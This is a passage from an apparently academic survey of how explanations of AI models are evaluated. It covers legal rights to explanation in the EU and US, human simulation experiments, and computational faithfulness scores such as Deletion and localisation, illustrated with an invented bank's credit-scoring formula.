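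The invented bank's scoring formula shows why scope matters. A validator who reads it will soon notice that applicants gain three points for every year in their current job, with no upper limit. Someone who earns £5,000 a year, has no debts and has spent 12 years in the same job scores 61, one point above the threshold, and gets a loan they may be unable to repay. The refused applicant's explanation can be accurate about her case but useless to the validator. It would not reveal the flaw, because her five years in the job added only three points to her score relative to the average.

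Even if the bank correctly tells the applicant that her debts counted against her, she won't know how much to repay. The validator could calculate that amount from the formula in seconds.

How an experimenter should count errors depends on how much harm they do. Imagine that clinicians make 100 decisions about patients who may be deteriorating with each of two explanations, and get ten wrong each time. With the first explanation, eight of the errors are missed emergencies and two are unnecessary examinations. With the second, the numbers are reversed. The clinicians are 90 per cent accurate with either explanation, but most hospitals would prefer one to the other.

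The last row of the table may matter most for evaluation. A developer who reads that her model relies on the grass behind an animal can change the background, see whether the output changes, and quickly find out if the explanation was wrong. The clinician can examine the patient, which tests the model's prediction but not the reason given for it. The applicant can check that the bank has her income right, but she can check very little else. Readers like her depend most on the explanation being faithful and are the least able to notice when it isn't, so asking them whether they found it convincing would be a poor test of its faithfulness.

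These factors can differ within a domain and be similar across domains. *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts*, a survey by Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues of 42 studies involving medical practitioners, reports that medicine has no generally established way to evaluate explanations, partly because medical applications and types of data vary. A clinician with two minutes probably has more in common with a bank employee who must decide whether to block a payment than with a hospital statistician who has a month to review a model. An apparent difference between medicine and finance may therefore be a difference in available time or in the consequences of errors. But some differences do come from the domain itself, and the clearest of them come from the law.

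### What the law requires

Lenders have particularly detailed duties to explain. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union considered what a person can demand after an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her as a poor risk. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The score it disclosed suggested her credit was very good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

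An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought the applicant should get the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her on each factor, and a year's worth of scores produced by the same rule, so that she could check the agency's account. The EU's GDPR gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that this means an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to a person's data, and that the right's main purpose is to let people give their view of the decision and contest it. The Court said that handing over a complex formula or describing every step in detail is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible.

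The judgment therefore requires something like faithfulness, since the explanation must describe what the agency really did, and something like comprehensibility. The Court also said that the Austrian court could accept an account of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. If the agency believes that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The regulator or court may therefore get more detail about the same decision than the customer does.

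But the Court did not say what share of customers must understand an explanation, or how to test whether they do. Its account of the purpose does suggest what to measure. For example, an experimenter could give people refusal letters about cases that contain a known error and count how many find grounds to contest the decision.

Two newer European rights also cover decisions made partly by people. *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026), a blog post, describes the first. Under the revised Consumer Credit Directive, which the post says applies from 20 November 2026, people can ask for a "clear and comprehensible" explanation of any credit assessment that involves automated processing of their data, whereas the GDPR right covers only decisions made solely by automated means. The directive's wording does not include a test of whether people understand the explanation.

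The second is *Article 86* of the EU's AI Act (current text from the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk). It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The article does not define "clear" or "meaningful", and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making*, the European consumer organisation BEUC (2026) infers that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR right does. BEUC wants guidelines that require explanations to enable consumers to identify possible breaches of the law. This would be easier to test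 than clarity, because an experimenter could count the breaches that readers find.

It is unclear what someone can demand under Article 86 before 2 December 2027. Under *Article 113*, which the compliance company Holistic AI reproduces as amended in July 2026, most of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Article 86 is not among the exceptions, so on its wording it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the amendment postponed the rules that classify the listed systems as high-risk, along with the main duties attached to them. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, lists 2 December 2027 as the date these rules take effect.

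Older systems may remain exempt for longer. *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, a legal note published by Legal 500 (2026), lists creditworthiness assessment among the uses that the postponed rules cover. It adds that a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date falls under the AI Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. A private bank that installed a scoring model in 2026 and never significantly changed its design might never have to explain a decision under Article 86, although the GDPR or the credit directive could still require it to.

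American lenders follow an older and more specific rule, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough. According to the official commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help her, and the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her.

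When a lender uses a scoring system, one way the commentary describes to select the reasons is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for all applicants. For the bank's refused applicant, these are income and then debt, the same order as in her SHAP table. An auditor can repeat this calculation to check whether the stated reasons are faithful, but the American rule includes no test of whether applicants understand them. A notice that listed only "income" and "existing debts" could comply without telling her how much either would have to change.

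### What published standards require

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes understanding among its four principles. A system should provide evidence or reasons for its outputs. The people it serves should be able to understand the explanations. An explanation should correctly reflect why the system produced its output. The system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output. The second principle depends on the audience, so an explanation can satisfy it for a developer but not for an applicant.

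These principles are voluntary and have no required test or pass mark. Phillips and colleagues noted that researchers were still developing measures of explanation accuracy. They also applied the principles to people and concluded that people's accounts of their own judgements are often unreliable. A benchmark that used an expert's explanation as the ideal answer would therefore need some evidence that the expert knew why she had made her decision.

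The most recent standard is ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in September 2025. It describes ways to meet the explainability objectives of different groups, including industry, policymakers and end users. According to the scope statement in the Singapore Standards eShop's listing, *ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025* (2025), it also gives guidance on which methods suit which objectives at each stage of a system's life. The scope centres on purpose and reader, as does the work of Liao and colleagues, but it does not include a measurable test of whether readers have understood an explanation.

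## Experiments in which people predict the model

In a simulation test, readers predict the model's own output, so an experimenter can score them on any model she can run.

### How the test works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether tables of contributions, like the refused applicant's, help loan officers understand the bank's model. She randomly assigns the officers to two groups. In the learning phase, both groups study the same 16 past applications and the model's decisions on them, but only one group also gets a table for each application. She then takes these materials away and hands out new applications without the model's decisions. Every officer must predict the decision on each one, and she counts how many predictions match the model's.

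Each step blocks a way to score well without understanding the model. The refused applicant's table ends in a score of 45, so an officer who still had it could see from the score that the application was refused. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) cites three earlier studies that used the same items for explanation and testing. If officers could skip applications, a method that explained only a few easy cases would look very accurate. The group without tables shows how much people learn from the past decisions alone.

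In a counterfactual simulation test, the officer predicts the model's decision on an altered version of the application. The explanation can stay in view because it concerns the original.

If $r(x_i)$ is a reader's prediction for input $i$ and $f(x_i)$ is the model's output, the reader's accuracy over $n$ test inputs is the share that match, and the simulatability gain is the difference between the two conditions:

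$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[r(x_i) = f(x_i)\big], \qquad G = A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}$$

Some researchers divide the two scores instead of subtracting them, which can change a ranking. An improvement from 50 to 60 per cent is smaller than one from 80 to 92 per cent as a difference (10 points against 12) but larger as a ratio (1.20 against 1.15).

### Readers who guess the correct label

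A reader can score well without knowing anything about the model if the model is usually right. One of Hase and Bansal's models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and it was right on about 83.5 per cent of test records. Imagine a reader who is excellent at judging incomes and always names the correct label. A second reader does the same but has also learned from explanations to predict 60 per cent of the model's mistakes. Their scores depend heavily on how the experimenter picks the records:

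| | 1,000 typical records (835 right, 165 wrong) | 1,000 balanced records (500 right, 500 wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Always names the correct label | 83.5% | 50% |
| Also predicts 60% of the mistakes | 93.4% | 80% |
| Difference | 9.9 points | 30 points |

The first reader appears to be an expert on the model when tested on typical records, but she predicts no better than chance on the balanced sample, where the second reader's knowledge of the model is clear.

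Another shortcut is to predict the model's most common output every time. If the bank refuses 90 per cent of applicants, a reader who always predicts a refusal will be right 90 per cent of the time. Hase and Bansal blocked both shortcuts by including equal numbers of correct and incorrect outputs of each kind. In their counterfactual test, each altered input had an even chance of keeping the original output.

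A balanced sample contains more mistakes than the model ordinarily makes, so a score on it doesn't show how often the reader would predict the model correctly in ordinary use. Balancing also doesn't correct for readers who make the same mistakes as the model. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that language models acting as readers scored above 70 per cent on several balanced datasets without any explanations or examples, which requires them to share at least 40 per cent of the model's errors. People could share its errors too, for instance if a sarcastic film review fooled both them and the model. A balanced test therefore still needs a comparison without explanations.

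### Which explanations helped

Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on two models, the income model and one that classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. LIME listed the most influential words or facts with their weights. Anchor gave a rule under which the model would very probably keep its output. The prototype method showed a similar example that the model treated as typical, and the decision boundary method showed edits that would flip the output, one at a time. The fifth kind, a composite, combined the other four.

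The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Between them they completed 39 tests and made 2,166 predictions. In the forward test, they studied 16 examples without explanations and predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the same inputs again. The changes in accuracy, in percentage points, were as follows:

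| Explanation | Film reviews (both tests) | Income (both tests) | Forward test (both models) | Counterfactual test (both models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two changes in bold, for LIME on the income data and for prototypes in the counterfactual test, were statistically significant. They are weak evidence that those methods help, because 20 comparisons at the 5 per cent threshold would produce one significant result on average even if no method worked. The other results are also weak evidence that the methods fail, because the margins of error were mostly between 8 and 13 points either way, and a study this small could easily miss a real gain of five points.

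Later work has also described the figures differently. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) gives human accuracy in the forward test as 70.7 per cent without explanations and 81.9 per cent with LIME, but those numbers match Hase and Bansal's income results, which pool the forward and counterfactual tests.

An explanation can be accurate but not help readers predict the output for a counterfactual input. In one example from a film review, the model rated a sentence about a "bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as the condition for that output. When "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary" and two other words were changed, the output became negative. Anchor's rule covers only sentences that contain "bittersweet", so it gave readers no basis for predicting this change. Of the 13 responses people gave to this item after seeing explanations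 of various kinds, 7 were correct.

Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions in the counterfactual test. The composite was among the best-rated explanations for both models but produced no clear gain.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) object in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* that Hase and Bansal's participants always took the test without explanations before the test with them, so practice could have raised their second score. That is a real flaw, but practice should have helped with every method, and four of the five changes in the forward test were close to zero or negative. Colin and colleagues also criticise using correct labels in the learning phase, which may encourage people to predict the correct label instead of the model's output.

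Their own experiments, with 1,150 online participants, used separate groups. Some people learned from pictures and the classifier's outputs alone, while others also saw one of six kinds of saliency map. A further group saw a placebo map that marked visually striking regions without using the classifier. Colin and colleagues divided each group's accuracy by that of the group without maps, so a ratio above 1 means that the maps helped:

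| Task | Six saliency methods | Placebo map |
|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 1.06 to 1.34 | 0.95 |
| Leaves | 1.05 to 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Everyday images, half of them misclassified | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.94 |

Maps helped most with a classifier that told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. People without maps predicted about 62 per cent of its outputs, and those with the best maps about 82 per cent. Maps expose this kind of flaw well because a reader who repeatedly sees the snow highlighted can work out the rule. On the everyday images, people predicted no better with any method's maps than without maps. Perhaps a map that highlights the right object still doesn't show readers which features of the object the classifier used.

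The best format also varies with the data. In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) had 340 people predict the outputs of models of wine quality and mushroom edibility from weights, a decision tree or a mixture of the two. For mushrooms, people who could see the explanation predicted 78.7 per cent of outputs correctly with the tree and 65.6 per cent with weights. For wine, people working from memory predicted 63.9 per cent correctly with the tree and 72.3 per cent with weights. When people had to change one property of a wine so that the model's output flipped, they succeeded 26.8 per cent of the time with the tree and 43.6 per cent with weights. The participants were a select group, because another 300 people had failed the comprehension check.

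Hase and Bansal, Colin and colleagues, and Bin Rawshan and colleagues all report people's accuracy with and without explanations, but the difference between the two figures measures something different in each study. Hase and Bansal compared people's accuracy after seeing explanations with the same people's accuracy before seeing any. Colin and colleagues compared people who saw explanations with other people who did not. In Bin Rawshan and colleagues' study, participants in the trials without explanations had already studied them in other trials. Their accuracy with the mushroom tree fell from 78.7 to 63.9 per cent when the tree was out of view, a drop that measures how hard the tree was to remember.

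### Predicting a model without noticing its mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people who can predict a model also notice when it is wrong. They ran four experiments with about 3,800 online participants, who estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Most of the experiments were set on New York's Upper West Side. In the first, the model used either two features of an apartment or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its output. The two-feature formula was simple:

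$$\text{price} = \$350{,}000 \times \text{bathrooms} + \$1{,}000 \times \text{square feet} - \$260{,}000$$

Participants first guessed the price the model would predict. The simulation error is the distance $|m - u_m|$ between the model's actual output $m$ and that guess $u_m$. Errors were smallest among people who saw the two-feature formula. They were largest among people who saw the eight-feature formula, who did worse than people who saw no formula, so disclosing more of a model can make it harder to predict.

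Predicting the model better did not lead people to use it better. On ordinary apartments, people who saw the two-feature formula followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model, although on average participants would have done better to accept the model's prices.

The researchers then showed everyone an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula prices it at $1,516,000, but would price the same apartment with one bathroom at $816,000. Participants who could see a formula stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not. This difference appeared again in the second experiment, which scaled prices down to typical American levels, and in the fourth, but not in the third, where people recorded their own estimates before seeing the model.

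Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, when a message pointed out the layout, people who saw the formula and people who did not no longer differed significantly. A pilot study suggests that people who learn to value bathrooms as the model does may also adopt its mistakes. Participants who had seen the two-feature formula gave estimates closer to the model's price before they knew it, presumably because they had absorbed the formula.

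A benchmark based on simulation alone would rank the two-feature formula first, but the formula could be the wrong choice for an auditor who needs to catch bad prices. Balancing the sample does not solve this, because a reader can correctly predict that the model will value the apartment at $1.5 million without considering whether anyone would pay that much.

### Language models that explain their own answers

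Language models can write explanations that sound like a person's reasons, and readers may find them easier to apply than a list of weights. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether such explanations help people predict how a model will answer an altered question. The study appeared in January 2026, but its participants judged explanations from GPT-4, a much older model.

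The 28 participants were student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. In the first phase, they saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and an altered question, and predicted GPT-4's answer to the altered one. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its original answer. One question, for example, asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 said no, partly because Oscars and pins differ in shape and weight. The altered question asked whether Oscars modified to match the pins' specifications could replace the pins.

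There were 50 original questions, each with seven altered versions. Three versions came from different language models and the other four from specific kinds of edit:

| Altered question | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 58% | 58% |
| A condition reversed | 36% | 40% |
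| Context added | 76% | 82% |
| Key term replaced | 76% | 80% |
| Quantity or degree changed ("all" to "some") | 82% | 84% |
| Overall | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The overall gain was two points, or about 15 more correct predictions out of the 700 that Hong and Roth scored (100 for each question type). If the predictions were independent, the margin of error would be about five points either way, so the result would be compatible with no effect. As in Hase and Bansal's experiment, the same people did both phases in a fixed order, and some of the improvement could also come from practice.

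Participants' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, far more than their accuracy did. A study that only asked people how well they could predict GPT-4 would have reported a clear success.

The participants' written reasons show that an explanation helped when it stated a criterion that also settled the altered question. But one explanation misled a participant into abandoning a correct prediction. It compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and the participant inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

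Hong and Roth gave similar tasks to two language models acting as judges, and the explanations appeared to help the models much more than they helped people. Average accuracy rose by about 31 points for the weaker judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and about 15 points for the stronger one, GPT-4.1. But the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while the people had to choose yes or no.

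This difference accounts for much of the apparent advantage. In one condition, where GPT-4 had written both the step-by-step explanations and the altered questions, GPT-4.1's overall accuracy rose from 66.0 to 80.9 per cent. The share of questions it answered rose from 76.8 to 91.9 per cent, but its accuracy on those questions rose only from 86.0 to 88.1 per cent. On the questions that people also answered, overall agreement between human and model predictions was about 60 per cent in each phase, compared with 50 per cent if both had guessed at random.

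### Good predictions from intuition

People can often predict a model without an explanation. Hong and Roth's volunteers were right 82 per cent of the time when only a quantity or degree in the question changed, and many said they expected the model to repeat its answer when the altered question was nearly the same. The simulatability gain excludes such guesses, but here it could be at most 18 points, and if test items are too easy, even an excellent explanation can appear useless.

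An experimenter can make intuition less useful by hiding what the outputs mean. In a preliminary study, Bin Rawshan and colleagues called the outputs "Type 1" and "Type 2" instead of using labels such as "poisonous", so that participants could not rely on what they knew about mushrooms. This makes the result better evidence about the explanation but weaker evidence about real use, where a loan officer, for example, knows what a refusal is.

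A correct prediction also doesn't show that the reader knows how the model reached its output. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) treats forward simulation as a measure of what people can predict, which is only part of understanding. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) found that the gap between prediction and understanding can be very large. They tested 80 people on the step-by-step reasoning that two language models had written for simple maths problems.

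In one experiment, researchers deleted earlier sentences from a model's reasoning one at a time and had the model rewrite a later sentence, to see which deletions changed its meaning. Participants then had to pick which of four sentences had made a difference when removed. They were right 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. In a problem about how far a man sprints each week, the sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", while removing a sentence that gave the number and length of the sprints made no difference. The models had solved every problem in the test, so anyone who could do the arithmetic would have predicted all their final answers.

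## Computational scores and whether they track human understanding

Computational scores spare researchers the expense of recruiting readers, but the computing they require may offset some of that saving. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one saliency method on people at about $50 per task, while *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) reports some of its scores for only 100 of its 1,000 images because those scores take so much computing. A better score is useful to readers only if it goes with a better understanding of the model.

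### Perturbation scores

A perturbation score measures how a model's output changes when researchers remove the inputs that an explanation ranks as important. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) describes the basic procedure for images, called pixel-flipping. Researchers remove pixels in ranked order, starting with the highest, and record the model's output at each step. If the model relied on the highest-ranked pixels, the output should fall quickly. The common *Deletion* score averages the output over all the steps, so lower is better. *Insertion* reverses the procedure by starting from a blank or blurred image and restoring the highest-ranked pixels first, so higher is better.

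The invented bank's model can illustrate the calculation. An applicant with an income of £60,000, debts of £2,000 and five years in her job scores 91 and gets a loan. Two explanations agree that her income mattered most but disagree about what came second. The researcher can "remove" an input by replacing it with the average applicant's value (£42,000, £5,000 or four years) or with zero:

| Ranking in the explanation | Replacement | Score after one, two and three removals | Deletion score |
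|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, years | Average | 73, 67, 64 | **68.0** |
| Income, years, debt | Average | 73, 70, 64 | 69.0 |
| Income, debt, years | Zero | 31, 35, 20 | 28.7 |
| Income, years, debt | Zero | 31, 16, 20 | **22.3** |

The ranking that puts debt second scores higher when the researcher uses averages, and the one that puts years second scores higher when she uses zeros. Debts of £2,000 count in the applicant's favour when she is compared with the average applicant, but against her when she is compared with someone who has no debts.

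Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, used a *degradation score*, which compares two orders of removal:

$$DS = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(p_i^{\text{least}} - p_i^{\text{most}}\big)$$

Here $p_i^{\text{most}}$ is the model's output after the researcher removes the $i$ most important features, and $p_i^{\text{least}}$ is its output after she removes the $i$ least important. In the example that ranks income first, debt second and years third, and replaces removed values with averages, removing the least important features first gives 88, 82 and 64. Removing the most important first gives 73, 67 and 64. The differences are 15, 15 and 0, so the degradation score is 10 points. When the output is a probability, the score runs from −1 to 1, and a positive score means that the explanation's ranking is better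 than the same ranking reversed.

### Localisation scores

A localisation score measures how far the highlighted area overlaps with a region that researchers already consider relevant. Suppose a picture consists of 100 squares and the relevant object fills a block of 20. A heatmap highlights a block of 25 squares, 15 of them on the object. Its precision is 15/25, or 0.60, and its recall is 15/20, or 0.75. *Intersection over union* divides the shared squares by all the squares in either block:

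$$\text{IoU} = \frac{15}{20 + 25 - 15} = 0.50$$

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) describes two pass-or-fail versions. The *pointing game* counts a heatmap as correct if its most intense point lies inside the box people drew around the object. *Weakly supervised localisation* requires an intersection over union above 0.5. The heatmap in the example could pass the first test but would narrowly fail the second.

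These boxes show where the object is, which may not be what the classifier used. A faithful heatmap for the husky-and-wolf classifier would highlight the snow, miss the animal and get a very poor localisation score. Researchers can plant the relevant feature in artificial data so that they know where it is, but they still have to assume that the model learned to use it and not something else.

### Why the scores disagree

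In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of replacement matters. They applied more than 15 attribution methods to the same image classifier and calculated Deletion scores on over 2,000 images, varying only the replacement. The replacements included black pixels, average values, noise and shuffled patches. The ranking of the methods changed substantially with the replacement.

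They also proved that this happens with a linear model, which is a weighted sum like the bank's. Setting an input to zero changes the output by the input's weight times its value, so methods that rank inputs by that product get the best Deletion score. Adding the same kind of random noise to any input changes the output, on average, in proportion to the input's weight alone, so methods that rank by weight get the best score. A researcher could therefore favour one type of method by choosing the replacement.

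Insertion gave more stable rankings, but Picard and colleagues found that 80 per cent of its score came from images very unlike those the classifier was trained on. Good replacement values for the missing pixels would remove information while keeping the image natural, but none of the existing ones they tested did both. With most of them, the classifier still confidently assigned a class when the whole image consisted of replacement values. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) describes a related flaw in pixel-flipping: the model's output falls partly because information is lost and partly because scattered missing pixels make the image unlike its training data. Picard and colleagues designed replacement values for each model that improve the trade-off between removing information and keeping the image natural, but scores based on them would not be comparable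 with older ones.

Perturbation scores can also depend on which class the model predicts. If the researcher sets all three of the bank's inputs to zero, the model gives 20 points, which is a refusal. An approved applicant's result must therefore flip at some stage, even if the explanation ranks her inputs badly. A refused applicant's result starts and ends as a refusal, so it may never flip. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) found large differences between classes across four datasets and five attribution methods. The replacements that worked best on average often had the largest differences, so an average score can hide poor results for one class.

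Baer and colleagues built eight artificial datasets of curves to find out whether such differences reflect the explanations or the scores. Each dataset had a planted feature that distinguished two classes. In seven of the eight, localisation scores were higher for the class with the stronger or longer feature, so the methods did locate the feature better in some classes than in others. But degradation scores were often better for the opposite class, and the two kinds of score correlated only weakly, even though the researchers knew where the feature was.

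On real data they would not know, so they could not tell which score to believe. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites earlier work in which the best method on one faithfulness score was often the worst on another. It recommends using several different scores and reporting where they disagree. Some disagreement may come from an unclear question. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that researchers do not agree on what a saliency map is for or which user questions it should answer.

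### What toolkits settle

Quantus, a widely used toolkit, supplies ready-made code for many of these scores. Two teams that use the same score with the same settings should therefore get the same number, but each team still has to choose the score and the settings. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared three saliency methods using five scores from Quantus and two, Insertion and Deletion, from code by those scores' inventors. The study represented removed pixels in two different ways, because Deletion turned pixels black while Insertion started from a blurred picture.

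*XAI-Units* (2025) evaluates explanation methods using small tests with known answers, like those programmers use to check software. Such tests can show that a method fails on a particular kind of model behaviour. *XAI-Units* notes that without known answers, scores usually show only roughly how a method compares with others.

Other researchers have tried to build human judgement into the score. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, 2026) presents the PASTA score, which predicts which explanations people will prefer. It can compare saliency maps with concept-based explanations on one scale, but it measures preference, not faithfulness.

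### Changing correctness and nothing else

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, a 2026 experiment also led by Gregor Baer, tested whether more correct explanations help people predict a model's output. Its 200 online participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and 66 had a technical background. They saw curves of 200 time points and predicted whether an AI would label each one Class A or Class B. The researchers added a peak to every Class A curve and a valley to every Class B curve, each 30 points long and randomly placed. The rest of the curve had ups and downs of similar size, so participants needed help to find the part that mattered.

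A heatmap provided that help. In one group it covered the peak or valley completely, and in the other three the researchers shifted it sideways so that only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the highlighted area overlapped the feature. The heatmaps otherwise looked the same in every group. They stayed in view during the test, but showed only where to look, not whether the feature was a peak or a valley. Participants made 20 practice predictions with feedback and then 20 test predictions without it, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

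| Correctness of the heatmap | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70 and 55 per cent correctness than at 100, and lower at 70 than at 85. The comparison between 85 and 100 was inconclusive. Accuracy was an estimated 6.6 points lower at 85, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. The researchers found no meaningful difference between 70 and 55 per cent and could rule out a loss of 10 points or more, equivalent to two extra mistakes in 20 predictions.

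The paper interprets this as a threshold of correctness below which further errors no longer matter. But people with the 70 per cent heatmaps were only 4.4 points above chance, so their accuracy had almost no room to fall. The estimated losses from 100 to 85 and from 85 to 70 were similar, at 6.6 and 8.1 points, which would also fit a steady decline that stops when people are guessing. The experiment gives good evidence that large errors in the heatmaps make people less accurate, but it can't show whether small ones do.

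Participants were also split in a way that the averages don't show. When the heatmaps were fully correct, 23 of the 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 outputs correctly, while many others were close to chance. When the heatmaps were 70 or 55 per cent correct, nobody got more than 15 right. Less correct heatmaps therefore seem to have reduced the number of people who worked out how to predict the AI.

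It is unclear why so many people failed with perfect heatmaps. They still had to infer that the shape under the highlighting was what mattered, and 23 participants across the four groups described only the heatmap when asked what pattern the AI used. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* reported a similar difficulty in 2017. Fifty people used saliency maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to an image classifier, and they were right 52 per cent of the time, when guessing would have been right 50 per cent of the time.

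Some people also predicted well without being able to state the rule. Of the 23 high scorers with fully correct heatmaps, 12 named the peaks and valleys, 9 named something else and 2 reported no pattern. The other 11 may have learned to use the heatmap without understanding the AI, or may have found an abstract shape hard to put into words.

Participants' ratings of the explanations were a poor guide to how accurate the participants were. With fully correct heatmaps, five ratings, including how well people thought they understood the AI, correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43. In the other groups most correlations were near zero, so the ratings were least informative when the explanations were wrong. Even at 55 per cent correctness, where people were barely better than chance, 37 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, compared with 59 per cent at full correctness.

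The experiment's controls make it convincing but limit how far its results apply. The researchers assigned each label by the rule instead of training a model, so the simulated AI never made a mistake. An explanation that was right about the AI was therefore also right about the task, which would not be true of a faithful heatmap for a classifier that confuses snow with wolves. The participants were mostly lay people and typically spent 12 minutes on an unfamiliar task. A specialist who reads heart traces every day might notice a slightly misplaced heatmap. Real explanation methods can also make errors other than shifting one block sideways.

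The experiment also had no group without a heatmap, so it cannot measure a simulatability gain. The poor heatmaps may have been useless, or they may have distracted people from a pattern they could have found unaided. The experiment defined correctness as overlap with a known region, as a localisation score does. The result does not directly validate the perturbation scores that researchers use more often, because nobody can set a score such as Deletion to exactly 70 per cent.

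### Comparing real methods

Three earlier studies tested whether explanation methods with better scores helped people more, using real classifiers and real explanation methods. Colin and colleagues compared Deletion scores with the gains in their prediction experiments. Methods that scored as more faithful were no more useful, and in the two tasks where saliency maps helped, some of the least useful methods were among the most faithful. This evidence is weaker than the study's size suggests, because Colin and colleagues compared only six methods, and with six data points a correlation must exceed about 0.8 to be statistically significant.

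Colin and colleagues then looked for a better predictor. They estimated each map's complexity by how well JPEG, a standard image format, could compress it. Simpler maps were more useful for huskies and wolves, but the result for leaves was inconclusive. A more informative measure was how similar the highlighted regions looked in the two classes, as maps helped less when these regions were more alike. In the task where no map helped, the two classes were species of fox, and the highlighted regions looked much alike.

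Nguyen and colleagues instead measured how well people judged whether a classifier's label was right. They compared people's accuracy with the localisation scores of two heatmap methods on photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. The largest correlation was 0.22, for one method on everyday images, and the correlations for the other combinations of method and dataset lay between −0.12 and 0.07. People were often right even when the heatmap missed the object, presumably because they could recognise it themselves. The result shows that localisation scores are poor predictors of how well people make this kind of decision, but it does not show whether they would predict how well people understand the model.

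Kares and colleagues used all three types of measure. They showed maps from Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME to 166 technology graduates. Participants estimated how often a classifier was right about a class of images, such as ostriches, and predicted which of six further images it would label correctly.

| Method | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions | Best on how many of seven scores |
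|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% | 2 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% | 4 |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% | 1 |

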